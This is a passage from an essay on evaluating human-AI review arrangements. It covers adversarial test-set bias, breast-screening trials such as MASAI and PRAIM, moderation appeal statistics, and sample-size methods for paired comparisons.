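In the keynote *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, at *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection (DADC)* (2022), Sam Bowman of New York University argued against collecting a fixed set of attacks and continuing to use it to compare new models. Collecting examples that fool a particular model can distort the mix of cases until it no longer represents the task. It can also change the ranking of systems arbitrarily, to the disadvantage of any that resemble that model. Bowman did not object to using attacks to find weaknesses, gather training data or compare systems live.

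Ziegler and colleagues' results show the bias. Every classifier missed all the passages collected against it, because the writing tool accepted only passages that had got past that classifier. Testing the passages on the other classifiers was more informative. The final classifier caught most of the passages written to beat earlier versions, while those written to beat the final one almost always beat the earlier ones too. Retraining had therefore removed old weaknesses without adding many new ones.

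This bias usually favours human review over automated review. Suppose attackers write 500 disguised messages while testing them on the fully automated system, which catches 300. The service keeps the 200 that got through as its adversarial test set, so the automated system scores 0% on it. The fixed-threshold system sends 50 of the 200 to staff, who catch 28. It therefore scores 14%, and human review seems to add 14 points.

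With the fixed-threshold system, staff catch 28 messages that the classifier misses. But the system also sends them 50 of the 300 messages that the classifier would have caught, and they miss 8 of those. Across all 500 messages, it catches 300 + 28 − 8 = 320, or 64%, compared with 60% for the automated system. The gap is 4 points when the failed attacks are included, so most of the 14-point gap came from excluding them.

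Even the 4-point gain may be too high, because the senders weren't trying to get past human reviewers. People who attacked the fixed-threshold system directly would learn to write messages that the classifier passes with confidence, which staff never see. Yun and colleagues measured how much a borrowed attack can flatter a system. Their detector combines two tests. With only one of them switched on, the system withstood 64% of attacks designed to avoid the other test, but 46% of attacks designed to avoid the one in use. (They set the detector to flag half of all unaltered pictures for this comparison, so both figures are high.)

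### Altered cases that no longer deserve their label

A sender who scrambles a fraudulent message until nobody can read the account number gets past the classifier but can't defraud anyone. Counting that message as a harmful one the classifier missed makes the system look worse than it is.

Bartoldson and colleagues checked for this problem in their 2,629 images, using GPT-4 as a fourth rater. They kept an image's original label if at least two of the four raters chose it or if one person chose it with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images no longer fitted their labels. In 39% of those, the classifier and most of the people made the same mistake, often because the image now clearly showed something else. Human review can't correct such cases and arguably shouldn't.

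Dropping the 727 images raised the classifier's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The new figure is probably a little too high, because the researchers checked only the images the classifier got wrong. Some of the 7,371 altered images it got right may also have stopped fitting their labels, and dropping those would lower the score. The check was also small, and its three raters belonged to the team that built the classifier. A fairer check would cover both successful and failed attacks, with raters who don't know which is which.

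Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, asked crowdworkers to change words in a text until a classifier misjudged whether its tone was positive or negative. The study compared the crowdworkers' texts with those of four attack programs on naturalness, grammar and whether they kept their original tone. The crowdworkers were no better than the best programs at writing natural texts that kept their tone, but they needed much less computation. Human and software effort therefore can't be measured in the same unit, so an experimenter who uses both should fix the hours for people and the number of tries or amount of computation for software.

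### A fair attack on all three systems

The experimenter should give attackers the same goal for every system and state it as an outcome. For the message service, the goal could be to reach a user with a message that would persuade someone to move stolen money. If the goal were to fool the classifier, messages that staff later removed would count as successes. Attackers should also get the same information about the system they face, including its routing rule, and the same amount of practice time.

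All three systems still need the same base classifier. If the team retrains it on old attacks before adding reviewers, the fully automated system should use the retrained version too.

Suppose ten attackers spend 100 hours on each system over ten working days, with a random draw each day to decide who attacks which. Their messages arrive among ordinary traffic, so that reviewers can't tell when a test message is in the queue. A separate panel labels every attempt without knowing which system it faced or whether it succeeded. The results might look like this:

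| Result | Fully automated | Fixed-threshold | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that got through | 240 | 200 | 150 |
| Of those, still harmful according to the panel | 200 | 160 | 125 |
| Attacker minutes per harmful message that got through | 30 | 37.5 | 48 |
| Extra reviews per day | 0 | 60 | 150 |

The adaptive system is the hardest to evade, but the attack uses up 150 of its 500 daily reviews. Staff are 20 percentage points more accurate than the classifier on the messages they normally review, so losing 150 of those reviews could mean up to 30 fewer correct decisions a day on ordinary messages. For the fixed-threshold system, the loss would be up to 12. Combining evasion and lost reviews in a single score would hide this trade-off, and the right weights depend on how much harm each kind of message does. Since someone might attack the queue on purpose, a second round should ask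 attackers to create as much review work as possible.

Adaptive systems need longer tests than fixed ones. Over several days, an adaptive system may learn to recognise a disguise, or attackers may learn to send messages that shift its cut-off in the wrong direction. A one-hour test would miss both. One continuous attack on an adaptive system counts as a single run, however many messages it contains, because what the system learns early affects its later decisions. The experimenter therefore needs several separate runs, each from the same saved starting point, to calculate an uncertainty interval for the result.

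## Trials and observation in working services

A trial in a working service compares arrangements on the service's own cases, with its own staff and real consequences for mistakes. This removes much of the doubt that replays, recruited participants, planted cases and hired attackers leave about how a system would do in ordinary use. Breast screening has unusually large trials of this kind, in which hundreds of thousands of women have had their scans read under one arrangement or another. Later diagnoses can reveal cancers that an arrangement missed.

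### A randomised trial of triage by score

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, a program called Transpara first scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

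In MASAI, a person read every scan in both groups, and the classifier's score only determined whether a scan got a second reader. The trial therefore tested neither full automation nor a fixed-threshold system that decides cases alone. It also introduced the routing rule and the marks together, so its results can't show how much each contributed.

The saving in labour follows almost directly from the rule. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed Norwegian data in which the same version of Transpara gave 10.1% of scans a score of 10. At that rate, scans need an average of 1.1 readings each instead of 2, a cut of 45%. MASAI measured a cut of 44.2%.

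*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports the trial's first results, a safety check that required the AI-supported group to have more than 3 detected cancers per 1,000 women. Among the first 80,033 women, the rate was 6.1 per 1,000 in the AI-supported group and 5.1 in the control group. The requirement was weak, because the AI-supported group would have passed even with a detection rate 40% below the control group's.

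Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) then reported on the whole MASAI trial in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. According to Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review that covers all three MASAI reports, cancer detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.0 without, an increase of 29% (95% interval 9% to 51%).

### Cancers that surface later

The number of cancers detected is a poor final test of a screening system, because a cancer is counted only if the system calls the woman back. The count also includes some small cancers that would never have caused harm, so not every detection is a benefit. Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, come to light whichever system read the scan. A system that misses a greater number of dangerous cancers should have more interval cancers.

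The primary outcome of MASAI was interval cancers (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*).

| Per 1,000 women | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Total | 7.95 | 6.76 |
| Share of the total found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

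Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than screening in the control group, but only 0.21 fewer per 1,000 were found afterwards. Random assignment should have made the true number of cancers nearly equal in the two groups, so most of the remaining difference of 1.2 per 1,000 probably reflects cancers in the control group that were still undetected at the end of follow-up. The next screening may find some of these. Others might never cause symptoms, and finding such cancers is overdiagnosis, which leads to treatment without benefit. Sánchez notes that none of the three reports measured overdiagnosis or deaths.

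The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% could partly reflect overdiagnosis. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so every overdiagnosed cancer raises it. If the AI-supported group had found its 6.4 cancers per 1,000 but still had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000, sensitivity would have been 78.4%, so about two-thirds of the improvement would have occurred without any fall in interval cancers. More reassuringly, Gommers and colleagues found the improvement in invasive cancers but not in cancers still confined to where they started, which are the main worry for overdiagnosis. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

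Interval cancers take a long time to measure as an outcome, and there are few of them. The last women joined MASAI in December 2022, and the results came out in early 2026. The rates imply only about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other. Many interval cancers also don't depend on who reads the scan. Larsen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which about 20% to 30% of them were visible on the previous scan, so even perfect reading would leave most of them.

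### How the margin decides the verdict

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new arrangement is worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers set in advance. They calculate a confidence interval for the difference and declare the new arrangement non-inferior if the interval's unfavourable end is inside the margin.

The non-inferiority margin allowed the interval cancer rate with AI support to be up to 1.20 times the control rate. The measured ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. Because the upper limit was below 1.20, Gommers and colleagues declared AI support non-inferior. The same data would have failed the test with a margin of 15% or less. By the usual approximation, two more interval cancers in the AI-supported group would also have made the trial fail at the 20% margin.

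Passing the test didn't show that AI support was better, and failing it would not have shown that AI support was worse. The confidence interval includes both a 35% fall and an 18% rise in the rate of interval cancers. In absolute terms, The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a range from 0.70 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women to 0.28 more. ecancer's news report *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states that AI support reduces later diagnoses by 12%. That is the best single estimate, but a difference of this size could easily be chance.

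Percentage margins for different outcomes aren't comparable. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study that used a margin of 10% for cancers detected at screening. Screening found 5.7 cancers per 1,000 in PRAIM's control group, so the margin allowed 0.57 fewer per 1,000. MASAI's 20% margin allowed 0.35 more interval cancers per 1,000. PRAIM's smaller percentage therefore isn't clearly the stricter test, though the absolute figures also measure different outcomes, since a missed cancer may not surface until the next screening.

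The invented message service would face the same choice of scale. If its present system catches 90% of harmful messages, a new one could catch as few as 81% and still be within a 10% relative margin on catches. Misses could then nearly double, from 10% to 19%. The service should therefore work out how many extra harmful messages a margin would let through, and decide whether the labour saved justifies that number.

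Sloppy execution can also help a new arrangement pass a non-inferiority trial. If staff ignored a new screen, for example, the groups with and without it would get the same results, and the screen would pass. The trial report should therefore include how often staff used the new arrangement as intended.

### Reading the same women several ways

ScreenTrustCAD, a study at a hospital in Stockholm, needed no random assignment because two radiologists and an AI program each read every woman's scan. The radiologists didn't see the AI's answer. The researchers could compare two radiologists with one radiologist plus AI, with the AI alone, and with all three. According to a summary by Eisemann and colleagues, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% interval 0% to 9%) and called back 4% fewer women.

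Pairing makes a comparison much more precise, because each woman serves as her own control. In a smaller German study with a similar design, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists and the AI system Transpara read the scans of 15,356 women. The radiologists found 105 cancers, and adding the AI raised the total to 115, with a 95% interval for the increase of about 5% to 17%. If two separate groups of women had produced the same totals, the interval would have run from 16% fewer cancers to 43% more.

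However, this certainty comes partly from the counting method. A third reader can only add scans to those marked suspicious, so the comparison could never have shown a drop in cancers detected.

In both studies, a panel of radiologists discussed every scan that any of the readers had flagged, and decided whom to call back. These are Lehnen and colleagues' figures, where the row for one radiologist is an average over the ten who took part:

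| Who read the scans | Sent to the panel | Called back | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 1,403 | 689 | 105 |
| AI alone | 1,223 | 424 | 102 |
| One radiologist and AI | 1,848 | 704 | about 110 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 2,264 | 838 | 115 |

"AI alone" is misleading here, because people still checked everything the AI flagged. A fully automated system would have called back all 1,223 women the AI flagged, nearly three times as many as the panel did. The panel also saw the radiologists' opinions and the AI's marks. Nobody knows what it would have decided about an AI flag if no radiologist had read the scan, or how it would have handled a queue of cases flagged only by the AI.

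A shared decision also prevents researchers from using the best outcome measure, interval cancers. Suppose the AI flags a cancer that both radiologists passed, and the panel calls the woman back. Doctors then treat the cancer, so researchers can't learn whether it would have surfaced as an interval cancer under double reading. They can still count it as a miss for the radiologists, but they can't tell whether it was dangerous or overdiagnosed. MASAI could compare interval cancers because each woman's care followed only one of the arrangements.

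Lehnen and colleagues also counted only the cancers that this process found. Their table therefore omits any cancer that all three readers missed, which is why the three together have a sensitivity of 100%. Readers can also find the same number of cancers but miss ones of different severity. The nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were all of a low-risk type, while the 13 that it missed included four triple-negative cancers, which tend to be aggressive.

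### When radiologists choose their own cases

PRAIM was far larger than either paired study, with 463,094 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German sites, but the radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI. The program tagged a scan as normal if it looked clearly free of cancer. Its "safety net" warned radiologists when they judged a scan normal that the AI had rated highly suspicious. A scan counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used the program.

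Radiologists could already see the tags in the list of scans waiting for review. Some used the AI program to review the scans tagged as normal, then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious scans. The AI-supported group therefore received more of the easy cases, with 59.4% of its scans tagged as normal, compared with 53.3% in the control group.

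Eisemann and colleagues learned of this while they were still collecting data and had to change their analysis. They estimated how likely each scan was to get an AI-supported reading, given its tag and the radiologists who read it, and weighted each scan by its estimated chance of being in the other group. If a pair of radiologists used the AI for 90% of their normal-tagged scans, each of those scans gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the remaining 10% gets 0.9. The two groups then have the same total weight, and the comparison depends most on the kinds of scan that were about equally likely to be read with or without the AI.

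| Per 1,000 women | AI-supported, raw | Control, raw | AI-supported, weighted | Control, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women called back | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

In the raw figures, radiologists called back 16% more women with AI support, well outside the 10% margin. After weighting, they called back 2.5% fewer, which is within the margin. The raw increase is odd because the women in the AI group had easier scans, so presumably radiologists who call back many women used the AI more often. Whether the AI meets the margin therefore depends on the statistical model as well as the data.

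The weighting can correct only for the tag and the choice of readers. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with the AI replaced by a placebo, which should have no effect. The estimated effect was 0.8%, but its interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%. That is wide compared with the 17.6% increase in detection, so the check doesn't rule out a sizeable bias.

Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled results by type of study. Detection was 22% higher with AI support in five non-randomised studies, including PRAIM, and 13% higher in three randomised or paired ones. Ciurescu and colleagues suspect confounding, meaning that whatever led to the choice of system also affected the results. But the interval for the 13% estimate runs from a 17% decrease to a 55% increase, and MASAI alone found a 29% increase, so the difference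 between the designs could be due to chance.

PRAIM also allowed a rough test of a true fixed-threshold system. Eisemann and colleagues recalculated the results as if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal. Readings would have fallen by 56.7%, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. Only 20 of the cancers found in the AI-supported group would have been missed.

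That figure of 20 may be too low because it includes only cancers that radiologists noticed in scans they had seen tagged as normal. They read these scans in about half the usual time and found 0.13 cancers per 1,000, compared with 0.23 per 1,000 in control-group scans with the same tag. The gap could just about be due to chance, and selection may also play a part, but over-reliance on the tag would produce the same pattern. Interval cancers among these women should help to show how many cancers radiologists missed because of the tag.

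### Part live, part simulated

A randomised trial can test only one or two arrangements. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 in a Scottish study called GEMINI, running one live and simulating most of the rest. In the live arrangement, two people read each woman's scans as usual, for 10,889 women. When they passed a scan that the AI had flagged, senior readers looked at it again with the AI's marks. The senior readers reviewed 1,345 scans, called back 55 women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found by routine reading.

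The main arrangement combined this live step with a simulated one, in which the AI replaced the second reader whenever the AI and the first reader both judged a scan normal. Together, the two steps would have raised detection by 10.4% and reduced readings by up to 31%, with almost no change in the number of women called back.

The extra cancers are real, but the cause of the gain is less certain. The senior readers were told to call women back even for subtle changes, and human readers had already discussed and dismissed four of the 11 cancers. A second look by senior staff might have found some of these without AI. Testing this would have required a control in which the same panel reviewed an equal number of passed scans that the first readers had found hardest.

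The 31% saving has a weaker basis because it assumes that one senior reader would handle each extra review, whereas two or three did so in the study. With three, the saving falls to 19%. The simulation also has the usual limits of a replay. Even the routine readers may have worked differently during GEMINI, when they found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 8.0 in an earlier study at the same centre. De Vries and colleagues suggest that staff may have read more carefully because they knew about the study, though delays to screening during the pandemic could also explain the increase.

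A coding error reduced the sample by keeping the scans of 4,992 women from reaching the AI. This probably had little effect on the results, since routine readers found cancers at almost the same rate in the affected and unaffected women. The AI also rejected as unsuitable about a tenth of the scans it received. That exclusion matters more, because a service would still have to read those scans in the old way, so its overall gain would be smaller than the study's.

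### The same cut-off after an update

GEMINI used cut-offs that the researchers had chosen using older scans from the same centre. The AI's maker advised resetting them before the study, but there was no time. The AI then flagged 14.6% of scans, compared with 13.0% in the older data, possibly because the scanners' software had changed.

An update to the classifier can have a larger effect. Larsen and colleagues ran two versions of Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian scans. The MASAI trial used version 1.7, and version 2.1 became available to clinics in December 2024.

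| Scans that received a score of 10 | Version 1.7 (%) | Version 2.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All scans | 10.1 | 10.7 |
| Cancers that radiologists found at screening | 87.1 | 93.5 |
| Interval cancers | 45.0 | 44.5 |
| Healthy women whom radiologists had called back | 25.2 | 31.4 |

A clinic that used MASAI's rule and installed the update would still send scans with a score of 10 to two readers. Its workload would hardly change, but it would send them different scans. Of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found, 58 would gain a second reader and 11 would lose one. Among interval cancers, 23 moved up to a score of 10 and 24 moved down, so the share with a top score barely changed.

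The newer version therefore agrees with radiologists more often, both when they are right and when they are wrong, and is no better at finding the cancers they missed. It is unclear whether it would do better or worse than version 1.7 in a trial. Giving more healthy women a top score might lead to more false alarms, because the radiologists see the score.

This creates a problem for any trial with a slow outcome. By the time MASAI's interval-cancer results appeared, the maker had replaced the version it tested. PRAIM changed its AI model three times in 20 months, so its results describe an average of several systems. A service can't wait years after each update, but it can run both versions on the same recent cases before switching, as Larsen and colleagues did. It should count the cases that change route in each direction, because opposite changes can cancel out in the totals, and then choose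 the cut-off again. A trial should record the software version with every decision so that researchers can analyse each version separately.

### Appeals and platforms' error reports

Data from working services is plentiful in content moderation. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms publish figures on the accuracy of their automated moderation, such as the YouTube figures that Trujillo and colleagues compiled. Platforms can also count appeals, in which users challenge a decision, and reversals, in which the platform changes it. A difference between the reversal rates for automated and human decisions would be weak evidence of which is better.

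At the message service, the classifier removes 860 messages a day on its own, and 30 of those are harmless. Staff review the 500 messages the classifier is unsure about. They catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones, but they also remove 90 of the 400 harmless ones. Suppose that everyone whose harmless message is removed appeals and wins.

| Who decides | Messages removed | Harmless messages removed | Reversal rate (%) |
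|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, on the messages it keeps | 860 | 30 | 3.5 |
| Staff, on the messages they review | 180 | 90 | 50 |
| Classifier, if it decided the messages that staff review | 200 | 150 | 75 |

A published report would contain only the first two rows, and staff would look 14 times as unreliable as the classifier. The third row shows that the classifier would do worse than staff on the same messages. PRAIM had the same problem because its radiologists kept the suspicious scans for their old software, but Eisemann and colleagues could adjust for this because they had the AI's tag for every scan. Public counts of reversals don't include the classifier's confidence in each case, so readers can't make the same adjustment.

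Appeals also leave out most misses. Each day 80 harmful messages get through, 70 past the classifier and 10 past the staff, and their senders have no reason to appeal. The service could therefore lower its reversal rate by removing only the most blatant messages, while a larger number of harmful messages reached users.

Even for wrongful removals, reversals depend on who appeals. If the service made the appeal button easier to find, reversals might double with no change in accuracy. A reversal can also reflect new information from the sender, and the appeal reviewer may defer to the first decision. The labels "automated" and "human" are unreliable too, since Facebook's and Instagram's own reports don't match the Commission's database.

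Random assignment would make these records much more useful. The service could let the classifier decide a random tenth (50 a day) of the messages that would normally go to staff. Appeals from the two groups would then concern the same kinds of message, and so would fraud reports from recipients and banks. Those reports are the service's nearest equivalent to interval cancers, although some victims will never report. Because staff are 20 percentage points more accurate on these messages, the experiment would lead to about 10 more wrong decisions a day.

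## Sample sizes and a complete design worked through

The number of messages an experiment needs depends on the difference it has to detect, the noise in the results and the risks of error that the experimenter accepts. In the running example, the classifier alone is right on 97% of messages and the fixed-threshold system on 98%. Experimenters conventionally accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none (a two-sided 5% test) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the planned size (80% power). These choices enter the formulas as 1.96 and 0.84, which add up to 2.80, so the true difference has to be 2.80 standard errors from zero.

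### Separate samples or the same messages

If each system decides its own random sample, and p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, the formula is:

Messages per system = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

This gives 7.85 × (0.0291 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.0001, or about 3,800 messages for each system and 7,600 altogether.

If both systems decide the same messages, only routed messages can produce a difference, because the same classifier decides all the others. On routed messages, staff are right 80% of the time and the classifier 60%. If their errors are independent, staff alone are right on 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of these messages and the classifier alone on 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%. Since 5% of messages go to staff, these are 1.6% and 0.6% of all messages. Call these two shares b and c. McNemar's test, the standard test for two right-or-wrong results on the same cases, checks whether they differ by more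 than chance. The protocol for a dental trial, *Evaluation of different methods for the diagnosis of primary caries lesions*, gives the sample size for it:

Messages = [1.96 × √(b + c) + 0.84 × √(b + c − (b − c)²)]² ÷ (b − c)²

The experiment needs about 1,725 messages, of which staff read only about 86. A rough check gives the same result. Staff alone should be right on about 28 of those 86 and the classifier alone on about 10, a difference of 17.25 before rounding. The standard error of that difference is about √38, or 6.2, and 17.25 ÷ 6.2 is 2.8. The panel has to label only the 38 or so messages on which staff and the classifier disagree.

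Standard software makes it easy to get this number wrong. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes a shortcut of multiplying the sample size for separate samples by one minus the correlation between the two systems' results. With three of the five calculators Kotawala tried, this gives half the required sample size. In the running example, it would give about 830 messages.

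The same mathematics gives the smallest difference a finished study could reliably have detected, about 2.80 × √(share of cases on which the systems disagree ÷ number of cases). *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compared two ways of choosing video frames for a model that answers questions. On 200 questions, one method alone was right 18 times and the other alone 17 times. With 35 disagreements, the study could reliably detect only a difference of 8.3 points or more, so the close counts do not rule out a smaller real difference.

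Showing that two systems are equally good takes more data than finding a difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses a standard test that requires the whole 90% interval for the difference to fall within a chosen margin. With the disagreement rate in the running example and a margin of half a point, that test would need about 7,500 messages, even if the two systems were truly equal.

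The exact version of McNemar's test also can't reach significance in a small cell with five or fewer disagreements, even if all of them favour the same system (Schepers, Brannath and colleagues, 2026, *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test*). *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the exact version has considerably less power than the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result.

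### When staff and classifier share mistakes

The figure of 1,725 assumes independent errors on routed messages, so a classifier's mistake on a message makes a reviewer's mistake neither more nor less likely. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives the usual range for the disagreement rate, from the difference in accuracy (here 20% of routed messages) to the rate under independence (here 44%). At the low end, staff are right whenever the classifier is, and the experiment needs about 780 messages. The rate can exceed this range if staff are more likely to be right where the classifier is wrong. In the most extreme case, staff and the classifier disagree on 60% of routed messages, and the experiment needs about 2,350.

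Human reviewers and classifiers are likely to share more mistakes than they would if their errors were independent. On the 122 questions where Xu and colleagues' model was least confident, the accuracies of the model, the human majority and oracle routing imply that only the model or only the human majority was right on 41 questions. Independent errors would have produced about 57 such questions. Assuming independence therefore usually makes the sample too large, which is safer than making it too small.

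A pilot can measure the disagreement rate, but a small one gives a poor estimate. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models*, a study of diagnosis in intensive care, based its sample size on a pilot of 30 cases. The specialised model alone was right on seven and the other model alone on four, a lead of 10 percentage points. But the researchers planned for a lead of 18 points, which they calculated would need 156 cases. Unless the two figures refer to different pairs of models, they can't both be right. A 10-point lead would need about 440 cases.

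### A plan that expected too large a gain

Xu and colleagues simulated their study in advance to find how many questions they needed for 90% power. They took their assumptions from an earlier study in which the AI was right on 87.7% of questions, people on 80.6% and a hybrid on 89.3%. They found that 250 questions would be enough to compare people with AI, but that comparing the hybrid with AI would take 1,500.

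Their test set held only 952 questions because calibration used the rest. The hybrid gained 0.4 points, compared with 1.6 in the earlier study, and they estimate that their study had 5.4% power to detect this gain. A test at the 5% significance level gives a positive result 5% of the time when there is no effect, so a positive result was barely more likely with this gain than with none. Even if the hybrid never replaced a right answer with a wrong one, 80% power would require about 1,900 test questions, or more than 3,000 questions including the calibration set.

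The simulation may also have overstated the effect. It used a coefficient from the earlier study that multiplies the odds of a right answer by 1.5. This raises an 87.7% chance of a right answer to 91.5%, a gain of nearly 4 points instead of 1.6. An experimenter should check that a simulation reproduces the average gain it is supposed to represent.

### Repeated answers from one reviewer

The calculations so far treat every human answer as independent, but a reviewer who doesn't know a slang word will misjudge every message that depends on it. From a hundred answers by one person, an experimenter learns a lot about that person and little about the other reviewers. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by the design effect:

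**Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × correlation**

Here m is the number of routed messages each reviewer reads, and the correlation is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between reviewers. Suppose the correlation is 0.05, which in the running example means that reviewers' leads over the classifier on routed messages have a standard deviation of about 14 points. The design effect grows as each reviewer reads more messages, so the experimenter has to solve for the sample size and the design effect together.

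| Reviewers | Routed messages needed | Routed messages per reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | No number is enough | – |
| 5 | 580 | 117 |
| 10 | 143 | 14 |
| 20 | 104 | 5 |

The service's five reviewers would have to read nearly seven times as many messages as the 86 in the simple calculation. The true number is higher, because the formula treats the variation between reviewers as known, and five people are too few to estimate it well.

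Small correlations within groups increase the required sample size most when the groups are large. Kotawala examined a benchmark with 14 subjects and about 860 questions in each. For one pair of models, a correlation of 0.036 within subjects raised the required number of questions from 432 to 13,621.

Experimenters can avoid assuming a correlation by resampling whole reviewers. They draw reviewers at random with replacement, keep each person's answers together, and recalculate the gain, repeating this thousands of times to see how much the gain varies. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) resampled whole queries because each query appeared in many conditions, and resampling single rows would have understated the uncertainty. The method works badly with only a handful of reviewers.

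### Treating reviewers and cases as samples

Researchers in medical imaging often have every reader read every scan, and analyse the results with a method called multi-reader multi-case analysis. It treats both the readers and the cases as samples from larger groups. For R reviewers and C cases, the variance of the average gain is:

Variance = (reviewer variance ÷ R) + (case variance ÷ C) + (remaining variance ÷ (R × C))

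Suppose the three variances on routed messages are 0.02, 0.28 and 0.10. If ten reviewers each read the same 100 routed messages, the variance is 0.02/10 + 0.28/100 + 0.10/1,000 = 0.0049, and the standard error is 7 points. That is just small enough to detect the staff's 20-point lead over the classifier. Adding messages shrinks only the second and third terms, so with ten reviewers the standard error cannot fall below 4.5 points.

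If the service will always employ the same five people, the analysis can treat them as fixed and leave out the reviewer variance, but the result then applies only to those five. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), for example, describes its main intervals as conditional on the raters because the analysis resampled participants but not raters.

*A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) shows how much the choice of sampling unit can matter. Four raters scored AI and human consultations on simulated cases and gave the AI the higher score in 107 of 115 pairs. A test that treated the pairs as independent gave a p-value below 10⁻²⁰. All four raters favoured the AI, and the result held when the researchers left out any one of them. But if the raters are the sample, four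 out of four would happen by chance one time in 16. The AI may well be better, but four raters can't provide evidence nearly as strong as the published p-value suggests.

### When no failure appears

A system that doesn't fail in a test may still fail in use. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. If the service tests 300 recruitment messages and misses none, it can rule out a miss rate above 1% at that confidence level. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, it would need to test 3,000 messages without a miss.

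Here n is the number of independent cases. If all 300 messages came from ten templates and the system caught either all or none of the messages from each template, the limit would be about 26%. The limit also applies only to cases like those in the test, so 300 failed attacks don't show that a better attacker would succeed less than 1% of the time.

### How much more data an interaction needs

Testing whether review helps more on shifted data than on clean data requires estimating an interaction, the difference between the two gains. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises that testing an interaction takes about four times the sample of a main effect, which here is the average of the two gains. It gives no derivation, but the factor follows from the variances. The difference between the gains has the same variance as their sum. The average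 is half the sum, so it has a quarter of the variance, and estimating the difference equally precisely takes four times as many cases.

The factor of four therefore holds only if the interaction is as large as the average gain. In general, the factor is:

4 × (average gain ÷ interaction)²

In the grid of twelve cells, the fixed-threshold system gained 4 points on clean data and 6 on shifted data. The average gain is 5 points and the interaction, which is the difference between the two gains, is 2 points, so testing the interaction takes 25 times as many harmful messages as testing the average gain. If staff and classifier disagree on 5% of harmful messages on clean data and 10% on shifted data, the average gain takes about 230 harmful messages to test and the interaction about 5,700. The adaptive system gained 3 points on clean data and 12 on shifted data. Its interaction of 9 points is larger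 than its average gain of 7.5, so testing the interaction takes only 2.8 times as many messages.

### Many comparisons

Comparing three systems two at a time on four kinds of data takes twelve tests. If the systems didn't differ and the tests were independent, a 5% significance threshold for each test would give a 46% chance of at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With twelve tests, this raises the required sample by about 75%. Holm's correction is less strict but gives the same protection against false positives. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping when a p-value exceeds its threshold.

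The other remedy is to run fewer tests and choose them before seeing the data. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for unfair treatment, runs its tests only on results pooled over many topics. For single topics, which have 30 to 40 pairs of prompts each, it reports an interval but no test. The analysis program labels any group of fewer than 25 pairs "insufficient sample", so nobody can waive the minimum after seeing a striking result.

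Pre-registration means publishing such choices, with a date, before collecting the results. The depression study registered its hypotheses and locked its analysis code before comparing any model's ratings with the criterion. It later ran that code once on a separate confirmation set and listed every departure from the plan.

The trial guidelines also recommend a stricter limit of 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI, because early studies influence a young field. That would raise the required sample from 1,725 messages to about 2,900. A service choosing a system for its own use has less reason to be so strict, so the plan below uses 5%.

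### The question and the systems

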